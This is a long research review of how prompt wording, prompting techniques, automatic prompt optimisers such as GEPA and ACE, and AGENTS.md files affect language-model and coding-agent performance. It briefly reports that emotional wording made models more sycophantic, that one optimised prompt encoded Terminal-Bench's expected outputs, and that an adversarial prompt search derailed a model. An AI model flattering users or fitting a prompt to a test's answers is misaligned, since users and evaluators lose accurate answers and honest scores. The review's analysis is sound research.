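One test question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. The model answered correctly until "Answers" in the template was changed to "ANSWERS". The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" only went from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In other cases, the answer stayed the same even though 60% to 80% of the important effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

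Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found that rewording a prompt had less effect on larger models, on instruction-tuned models and when the prompt included solved examples. This is compatible with the earlier finding that none of these removes the effect. However, their measure uses the probability of an answer token, so some of the instability may be in how a model would phrase its answer.

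Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a possible mechanism. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the network's internal vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y)$ the probability of the correct next token. If the vectors are close, the difference in log-probability is approximately bounded:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

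The first factor is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the vector, and the second is the distance between the two vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, although one might expect a network to bring such prompts closer together as it processes them.

A high upper bound allows a large difference in output but does not prove one exists, and the approximation becomes less reliable as the distance grows. Liu and Chu also forced the two vectors to match at a chosen layer, and the outputs became less sensitive to rewording. This is more direct evidence, although making the internal states identical should bring the outputs closer anyway. The largest model they tested had only four billion parameters.

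No template seems to be best for every question. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) attributes 54% of the variation on individual examples to the specific combination of template and example. Sadrieh then trained models on many phrasings at once, using methods that reduce conflicts between the updates from different phrasings. This nearly halved the variation per example when all the weights were trainable, with little loss of overall accuracy. Training can therefore make a model much less sensitive to wording while its average performance stays about the same.

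### Current models and agents

On some tests, rewording the prompt barely changes the scores of strong reasoning models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt just asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert and prescribed a method, and a third asked for only the letter of the answer. Across 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. A better prompt could not raise these scores much because they are already close to 100%, but QwQ-32B had more room to improve and still scored between 93.2% and 93.3%.

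In Ku's separate test of 77 questions, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared on the 1,037 questions, where the model scored 63%, 62% and 63%. With 77 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of more than five points, so many reported gains from rewording on small tests could be noise. Turning off the chain of thought had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to eight points for the two models that allowed it.

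Wording can matter more in tasks without a single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how far the creatures that models imagine depart from familiar ones. Across six wordings of the request, including "imagine" and "picture", Claude Opus 5.5's average ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude scored higher than Astra with four of the wordings and lower with two. Each new wording had only ten responses per model, and the score measures a style of answer rather than success at a task.

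Agents may be more vulnerable to rewording because an early misreading can affect every later action, as *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents with 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They rewrote each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, most leading models lost little accuracy. On GAIA, accuracy fell markedly for several models, and the latest models were generally only modestly better than earlier ones.

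Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A customer-service agent has few valid actions, so a rewritten request still leads to much the same steps. A slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a different web search, and later steps can compound the error. *From History to State* (2026) also found that the effect varies by task. Rewording the instructions lowered a trained Qwen3-8B agent's success rate from 76.8% to 72.2% in an online shop but only from 89.6% to 89.1% in a simulated household.

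Rabanser and colleagues' measure can overstate how much rewording a prompt lowers accuracy. It divides accuracy with rewritten prompts by accuracy with the original ones and caps the result at 1, so it counts chance losses but not chance gains. Agents often got different results even when they repeated an identical task. Some rewrites also change the task. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewritten version gives away two of the steps by naming France and Paris.

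### What follows from a change in the score

Suppose a model scores 60% with one prompt and 70% with a paraphrase, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the scoring software misread some answers, the model may have performed equally well both times. If the scoring is sound, the second prompt did help, but a true paraphrase adds no fact or procedure, so the model must already have been able to produce the extra correct answers from the same information. The paraphrase elicited that ability without changing the single-pass, chain-of-thought or system limits.

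Whether rewording a prompt changes ability depends on what "ability" means. The more useful definition is the model's range of performance across wordings of the same request, which makes a single-prompt score one sample from that range. If ability instead means reliability with one exact prompt, then it rose from 60% to 70%, and the improvement is real for a user who always sends that prompt. But by that definition, a model has a different ability for every wording of the same request.

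This argument applies only to rewording, not to prompts that add a hint or a procedure, like those of Yu and colleagues or Raju and Netrapalli. Whether a model's score changes with punctuation or paraphrasing is not evidence about whether such additions can extend what the model does.

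## How much prompting techniques and automatic prompt search add on current models

Much popular prompting advice suggests adding something to the prompt, such as solved examples, a request for reasoning, an expert role or a promised reward. These additions often help little on current models, partly because the models already do what the additions were meant to make them do. Programs that search for better prompts still find large improvements on some tasks.

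### Examples and step-by-step requests

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper made solved examples a standard part of prompts in 2020. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested such examples on 29 open-weight models using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained five solved examples that showed only the final answer. When the prompt asked for just the answer but the model could write more, the examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average. When the researchers forced an immediate answer, by writing the start of the answer themselves and stopping the model after 16 tokens, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

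The two results differ because many models reason in writing even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. The share of unforced answers that ran past 16 tokens was 43.7% without examples and 4.0% with them. The models seem to have copied the examples' answer-only style and skipped the written reasoning. Examples that include reasoning would probably not have this effect.

Chain-of-thought prompting originally used such examples. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Kojima and colleagues found that year that the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved results on many benchmarks without any examples. That sentence often helped less than a prompt written for the task.

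Written steps still help because they give the model more computation before it answers, but asking for them can only add reasoning that the model would otherwise have skipped. Ariel and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, on 398 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Step-by-step prompting scored 16.0 points higher than forcing the model to answer without written steps, but only 2.7 points higher than asking for the bare answer, because Qwen4-Max answered 79% of those requests at length anyway.

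Let $C$ be a model's accuracy with step-by-step prompting, $F$ its accuracy with forced answers, and $w$ the share of long answers when the prompt asks for a bare one. If long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones, and short answers as accurate as forced ones, the request adds

$$(1-w)(C-F)$$

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

The formula shows why a prompting technique adds less once models are trained to do what it requests. Training a model to reason unprompted pushes $w$ towards 1, so the gain from requesting reasoning shrinks towards zero, even if $C-F$, the value of the reasoning, stays large. This has gone furthest in reasoning models. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so they reason whether or not the prompt includes "think step by step".

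The formula is only approximate, because some long answers merely restate the question. A language model judge found a reasoning step in 68% of the long answers on MATH-500. The correction also failed on HotpotQA, where reasoning added little. But spontaneous reasoning is hard to suppress. The open-weight models answered a third of the GSM8K questions at length even when told not to show any working "under any circumstances".

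### Expert personas

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that tell a model to act as an expert, using nine open-weight models and 27 tasks with definite answers. Depending on the model and the type of role, the expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. In one of the better cases, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks when its role named a fairly narrow field, such as abstract algebra. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, hurt more than expertise helped, and lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

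A role can change the answer more when the question is open-ended. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table compares the scores of answers given without a role with those of answers given with an expert role chosen for each question.

| Quality | No role | Chosen expert role |
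|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.38 |

The role made answers more expert in tone and harder to read. It helped slightly with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, but hurt when users wanted a concept explained. These models are old, but Ku's law school test suggests that newer ones respond similarly, since a prompt with an expert role barely changed GPT-5's score.

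### Threats, rewards and politeness

Patel and Liang (2026) note in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that earlier studies had reported better results from emotional wording. They found that positive wording made answers more accurate but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

The largest recent test of rewards found no effect. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and counting zeros in a table. The study was preregistered, and every model attempted each task 20 times per prompt. Average accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt, 68.1% when the prompt ruled out any payment, and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct answer. Some p-values in the paper's tables are above 1,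 which is impossible, but each average covers 3,680 attempts, so an effect of more than two or three percentage points would probably have been visible.

A prompt can change how much a model writes before it answers, so Belotti and colleagues go too far in saying that a model always exerts its maximum effort because the prompt cannot alter the inference procedure. Their experiment also capped each response, including reasoning, at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for a promised bonus to lengthen the reasoning.

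The evidence on threats is much weaker. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a model with only 0.8 billion parameters passed every hidden check in 9 of 20 runs with threatening wording and in 1 of 20 with calm wording. Approving wording also led to 9 passes, so the threat itself was not necessary. The 20 runs covered only four tasks.

Politeness has a larger effect on single questions than on averages. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction. Chance cannot explain a difference that large over 100 attempts. The gains and losses cancelled out across the whole benchmark, and a user could not know in advance which wording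 would help on a given question. Neither model has a separate reasoning phase, and the effect may be smaller in models that have one.

### Automatic prompt search

A program can test prompts on the task itself instead of relying on general advice. It proposes a prompt, runs it on sample tasks, has a language model read the failures and write a revision, and keeps the revision if the score improves. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard in general, so these programs look for a good one.

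Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one of the best-known methods. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and a pool that contains only that prompt. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training tasks.
2. It collects the model's reasoning, tool calls and scores, along with any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
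3. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

When GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next, it considers every prompt that scores highest on at least one validation task, unless another prompt is at least as good on all of them, and it favors prompts that lead on many tasks. It can therefore build on a prompt that is mediocre overall but solves one unusual problem. Always revising the prompt with the best average is simpler, but the search can get stuck when that prompt has no easy improvements left. On four benchmarks, GEPA's rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the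 best prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. A rollout is one run of the system on one task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO (24,000 rollouts) | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
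| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO gained 3.7. MIPROv2, an older prompt optimizer that searches for instructions and examples together, gained 2.6. GEPA learns faster because a written error message contains more information than a single score. But the comparison does not show that prompts can ultimately improve performance more than training can. The paper notes that other projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts for GRPO. GRPO also scored higher on AIME, where GEPA's prompts could explain a method but not improve the model's execution of it. The AIME result is uncertain because the test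 had only 30 problems.

GEPA usually rewrites a prompt as a whole, which can lose detail. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, give an extreme example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that has a model rewrite its accumulated notes after each task. In one step, the model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes.

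Their own method, ACE, keeps a list of short entries instead. One copy of the model attempts tasks, another extracts lessons from the results, and a third turns the lessons into entries, which ordinary code adds to the list. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, DeepSeek-V3.1 with its reasoning mode off scored 42.4% on average with the original prompt, 46.4% with GEPA and 59.4% with ACE. ACE used 357 rollouts, compared with 1,434 for GEPA. On two financial tasks, the average score was 69.1% without optimization, 72.5% with GEPA and 81.9% with ACE.

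ACE depends on good feedback. On AppWorld, it still reached 57.2% without the correct answers, because failed code shows that something went wrong. On FiNER, a task of labelling items in financial reports, learning during the test without the correct answers lowered ACE's accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. ACE uses a fixed procedure for building its notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later system that also lets an agent revise this procedure. That system reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with about a fifth of the rollouts.

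### When the search finds nothing

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Accuracy on 250 MATH-500 problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. DeepSeek improved mainly by giving answers in a form the scoring software could read, while Qwen solved more problems correctly.

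On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model. For Qwen, it returned the one-line prompt it had started with. This was not a replication of the experiment in which GEPA had its largest gain, because the tasks differed. In that experiment, the system had to search for articles, and GEPA improved its search queries. Giummarra and colleagues put the relevant paragraphs in the prompt, so there were no queries to improve.

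For DeepSeek, the chosen HotpotQA prompt gained 1.3 points on the validation set and lost 0.8 on new questions. Such reversals are common when a program keeps the best of many candidates, because the winner is often partly lucky. If $k$ prompts are all equally good and the program tests them on $n$ tasks, the winner appears to gain about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score differences per task. With nine prompts and 100 tasks, this came to 3.8 points, so a gain of 1.3 meant very little.

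Other prompt searches have also produced small gains or none. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA used about 8,000 evaluations to search for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions as often as people do, and found none better than the original. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA started from a hand-tuned prompt and produced one 4.5 times as long, which gained 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another. Large gains are more likely when the starting prompt leaves out something the model needs.

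### New information or elicitation

A HotpotQA prompt that GEPA found for GPT-4.1 Mini shows what automatic prompt search can add. The original prompt only said to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version explains that the system has already searched once with the user's question, and that the second query should find what the first search missed. It gives "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as an example query for when the summary covers only a small parish. A model could hardly infer the system's design from the original prompt, so part of the gain comes from new information. The model could already write a good query, and the new prompt elicited that ability.

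Sometimes prompt search adds information about the test itself. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a system prompt for Terminal-Bench from 5 lines to 195. The additions name individual tasks and list exact file paths, error messages and even the output that the tests require. Such a prompt can greatly raise the score on those tasks without improving performance on others.

Information can also come from outside the tasks. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to improve GPT-4o's programs for a new type of AMD chip. Whenever a program failed, the search looked up relevant passages in technical manuals and worked them into the prompt. A single prompt raised the programs' average use of the chip's vector units from 4.3% to 26.9%. The search and the final test used the same tasks, so the result may not carry over to others. But it is a clear case of text raising the system limit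 by supplying facts the model apparently lacked.

In another experiment, they ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to otherwise normal instructions, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. GPT-5 Mini still had its mathematical ability, so a search that started from the bad prompt and removed the trivia would gain 66 points by elicitation alone, without any new information.

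### Whether found prompts transfer to other models

Facts about a task should help any model that lacks them, but wording tuned to one model's quirks may not help another. Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 Mini with the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3-8B, unchanged. The table shows GPT-4.1 Mini's gains in points over the original prompts.

| Task | Prompts found for GPT-4.1 Mini | Prompts found for Qwen3-8B |
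|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| PUPA | 15.9 | 11.5 |
| HoVer | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| IFBench | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Average | 12.2 | 9.0 |

About three quarters of the average gain transferred. Most of it came from HotpotQA, where the prompt describes how the system works, and relatively little came from mathematics, where there is less to describe. This fits the idea that information transfers better than wording, but six tasks and one pair of models are too few to establish it.

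Transfer was worse in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tested 11 models on ANLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another. Using a system prompt optimized for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports better results on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language problems. Prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually beat the original prompts on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but the gains were generally smaller, and in a few cases the optimized prompt did worse than the original.

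Newer models do not always benefit from prompts that helped another model. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt that GEPA found by searching with DeepSeek-V3.2 worked best on that model, but a hand-written step-by-step prompt did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The examples in a prompt can also be specific to one model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the example in a prompt to the minimum that a given model needed. The examples shortened for Gemma-2-9B worked on all five other models, while the one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none.

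Providers now write separate advice for each model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to nine guides for recent Claude models. The guide for Claude Fable 5.2 covers prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 covers prompts written for use without reasoning. Some advice, such as giving clear instructions and specifying the output format, still applies to every current Claude model. Anthropic recommends retesting any technique that names a particular model before using it with another model.

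## What system prompts and repository instruction files change in practice

Automatic prompt search needs a benchmark to score each new version, but most system prompts and AGENTS.md files are developed less formally. A developer writes one or has an agent draft it, then adds rules as the project goes on. In controlled tests, AGENTS.md files have clearly changed how coding agents work but have had little measurable effect on how many tasks the agents complete.

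### Contents, adoption and promises

A repository is a project's code folder and its history. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories in thirteen programming languages, all with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks). In October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their top folder. The share was 59.6% among the 89 most-starred repositories, 40.8% for TypeScript projects and 13.0% for C projects. When a project has both files, CLAUDE.md usually just points to AGENTS.md.

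The median set of instructions is 818 words long. On average, about half of the statements in a set are rules, 30% describe the project, and the rest are references such as commands and links. Half of the repositories require the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Three quarters of all directives come without a reason. Language models labelled the statements, and their subject labels matched a human reviewer's only about half the time, so the shares for particular subjects are rough.

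In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) had people classify 332 files by topic. Testing appeared in 76% of the files, implementation details such as code style in 71%, and the project's architecture in 68%. Security and performance each appeared in fewer than 15%.

Many agents have a command, usually called /init, that examines the repository and drafts an instruction file. Zarzycki found the signature of such a command in about 16% of the instruction sets. Developers had edited four in five of all the sets after creating them, so a single file can mix generated and hand-written text.

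System prompts contain many of the same kinds of rule. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions from different sources, sorts rules into seven families: professional writing, output control, code style, workflow, quantitative limits, conditional logic and tool use. But a provider writes one system prompt for all users of its agent, so the prompt can set general habits but cannot contain facts about a private project. In the harness experiments described earlier, neither a list of general working rules nor the elaborate prompts of Claude Code and Codex produced a measurable gain.

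Agent developers strongly recommend repository instruction files. The files are meant to help agents navigate a repository, run the right commands, follow the project's style and solve more tasks (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026). Vendors are more cautious about whether agents will follow the files. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) notes that vendors' guides describe them only as advice.

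### Success rates with and without a file

Gloaguen and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, published the largest controlled test in February 2026 and later revised it. They built 138 tasks from past changes to 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, because the projects in standard benchmarks had no such files. They also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular Python projects.

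Each agent attempted each task once without a file and once with a file that its own /init command generated. It also attempted each of the 138 new tasks once with the developers' file. The table shows how many of those tasks each agent solved.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
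| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised scores by 2.4 percentage points on average, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the files had no effect (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered scores by about 2 points on these tasks and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, and neither drop was statistically significant. The developers' files did, however, significantly outperform the generated ones (p = 0.038).

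These results do not show that the effect is zero. A gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6, which would matter to many developers.

The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

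Many people know this study by the figures in its first version. InfoQ (2026) reported that generated files reduced success by 3% and that human-written ones raised it by 4%, and Osmani gives similar numbers in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*. An earlier abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* stated that the files "tend to reduce task success rates". Vaughan (2026), in *What the ETH Zurich Paper Gets Wrong (and Right) About AGENTS.md*, describes a wave of advice to delete the files. The current version supports the weaker conclusion that the files made agents more expensive to run without a reliable gain.

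### What the agents did differently

Logs of the agents' actions rule out the simplest explanation, that the agents ignored the files. Agents ran uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. Part of this gap is expected because projects that name uv are also the ones that use it. But on the same tasks, agents used such tools more with a file than without one. They also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code.

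Overviews of the repository did not help agents find the right code faster. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had an overview, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real change had modified. Neither developer-written nor generated files meaningfully reduced that number. GPT-5.1 Mini took significantly more steps with an instruction file, because it ran commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

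The extra work accounts for at least part of the extra cost. With a generated file, GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite and 14% more on the new tasks. When the researchers removed the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 16% and 21% respectively, and its success rate did not change significantly. The agent seems to have been running extra checks that rarely changed whether its code passed the final tests.

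Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the files contain useful information that agents can also find elsewhere. They deleted all other documentation from the repositories and repeated the test without Claude Code. Generated files then raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. An agent that can open the README and the documentation folder apparently gains little from a summary of them.

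Steering an agent and raising its success rate are therefore different effects. An instruction steers an agent if it changes which commands the agent runs or the form of its code. It raises the success rate only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail, and only if it supplies what was missing. In the main experiment, the files steered the agents but did not measurably raise the system limit, because the agents could probably get most of the same facts without them. When the documentation was removed, the same text gave the agents information they could not easily get otherwise.

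### What was missing when agents failed

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) examined the failures themselves, testing Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times per condition, for 288 scored runs. The agents received no AGENTS.md file in one condition, received the whole file in the prompt in another, and could open pages of a project wiki as needed in a third.

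| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole AGENTS.md file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to open as needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Khatri then looked at four near misses, in which the agent's code failed only a few tests. One task required code that refreshes a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. In another, for the opshin compiler, the agent built a complete optimisation but introduced a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked engineering skill rather than facts about the repository.

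Khatri also reran two of the near misses, 36 times in all, and the AGENTS.md file never turned a failure into a pass. On the token task, Claude Code passed two of three runs without the file, one of three with it, and none of three with the wiki. Three runs per condition are far too few to show that the extra text did harm.

Four near misses are little evidence for a general explanation, and at least one is ambiguous. Khatri attributes that one to a missing "exact behavioral specification", which is a kind of information, but it belongs in the task description more than in a standing file.

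The experiment also has very low statistical power. In Khatri's own simulation, a design of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would require 120 to 200 tasks. Agents always passed or always failed most tasks, whatever the condition, so only a few tasks could have shown an effect of the file. Khatri's pass rates therefore add little to those of Gloaguen and colleagues, and the examination of failures is more useful.

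### Why another study found faster agents

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small changes from ten repositories, each with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median output fell 17%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. They did not test whether the code was correct, and only compared 50 outputs with the real changes to check that the agent had made a serious attempt.

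This seems to contradict the finding that files raise costs by about a fifth. The two results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Output is a tiny part of the tokens an agent uses, because the harness resends the conversation at every step. In the experiment by Lulla and colleagues, the median total token count rose by only 1.3%. But the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, because Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents took more steps and did more reasoning with the files.

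Khatri suggests that the two studies' results differ because they used agents from different families, and a task that reveals an effect in one agent may be too easy or too hard for another. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 in Codex. With the developers' files, it averaged 13.6 steps per task instead of 12.1, and its average cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54, though the cost figures have wide margins of error. The tasks in the two studies were not clearly different in size either. Lulla and colleagues allowed changes of up to 100 lines, and the average change in Gloaguen and colleagues' 138 new tasks was 119 lines.

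A better explanation may be that some instructions create work and others save it. An instruction to run all the tests after each change adds steps. The AGENTS.md file for opshin contains a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt became 23% shorter. On the login library, which has a fast test suite, attempts became slightly longer. The opshin result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri found it by looking through the data afterwards, so the mechanism is plausible rather than established. Nobody has sorted the files in the two larger studies by whether their instructions add or remove work.

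### How often agents follow the rules in real projects

Naming a tool in a file has a strong effect, but many rules concern things that are harder to observe. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared real instruction files with 6,541 commits (saved changes) that agents had made in 268 repositories. They had a language model write a small program to check each instruction that would leave a trace in the code, and were able to check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

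On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits. This average hides a sharp split: agents followed 54% of the instructions in every commit and 37% in none. The split is too extreme to be chance variation around 60%. If agents followed every instruction with probability 0.6 in each commit, independently, the share of instructions with five commits that had a perfect or a zero score would be

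$$0.6^5 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.09$$

With more commits it would be smaller still. The actual share among instructions with at least five commits was 86%.

Some of the split may come from the measurement, because a faulty checking program tends to produce the same wrong result every time. When Voria and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs, only 71% implemented their instruction correctly. The study also did not compare these commits with commits made without a file. An agent may score 100% on a rule because it would have written the code that way anyway, so the compliance rate does not measure how much the files affected the code.

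Agents complied more often with rules about implementation details (64%) than with rules about testing (49%). GitHub Copilot's commits complied more often (66%) than Claude Code's (52%), though the rules in the two agents' files may differ. File layout seems to matter little. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied four features of file structure, and adherence changed little, according to Zarzycki's summary.

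Besides hooks, developers can enforce rules with executable checks generated from the instructions in AGENTS.md. *ContextCov* (2026) presents a system that generates these checks and gives an agent feedback on violations while it works.

### The case for instruction files

Defenders of these files can accept all of the results above and still object that the tests measured the wrong thing. The tests used by Gloaguen and colleagues check whether a program behaves as the task description requires, so code that passes counts as a success even if it breaks the project's conventions and the maintainers would send it back.

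Many such conventions are impossible to guess, so one line of text can help where more reasoning would not, as with the release branches in the earlier example. Among the repositories with rules on commit messages in Zarzycki's census, 7.5% prohibit crediting an AI agent, while a smaller group requires it. More than a quarter of the files with rules on describing a proposed change require a test plan. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to such requirements and to unusual practices that the README does not cover.

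Instructions can also change qualities that pass rates don't measure, such as code length. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes RuleEvolve, which automatically revises a file of coding rules. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, an agent with the revised rules solved 99% and wrote 12.7 lines of code on average, compared with 21.7 lines under human-written rules. On a harder benchmark, GPT-5 Mini's pass rate was 46% with the revised rules and 31% with the human-written ones. Because this compares two rule files, part of the gap may come from human-written rules that lowered the pass rate.

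A rule can help for reasons other than its content. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* reports that in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026), explicit prohibitions were the only individual rules that improved performance, and randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules people had selected. If random rules help, the benefit cannot come mainly from facts about the project. The rules may instead make the agent more careful in general, which would be elicitation.

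Instruction files should help more when a project uses unusual tools or languages. The 138 tasks and SWE-bench Lite are all in Python, and Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that models may already know Python's tools so well that the files add nothing. Files can also help when a model's knowledge is outdated. The development server of the web framework Next.js adds a warning to AGENTS.md that the framework's interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data, and Zarzycki found this warning in 44 repositories.

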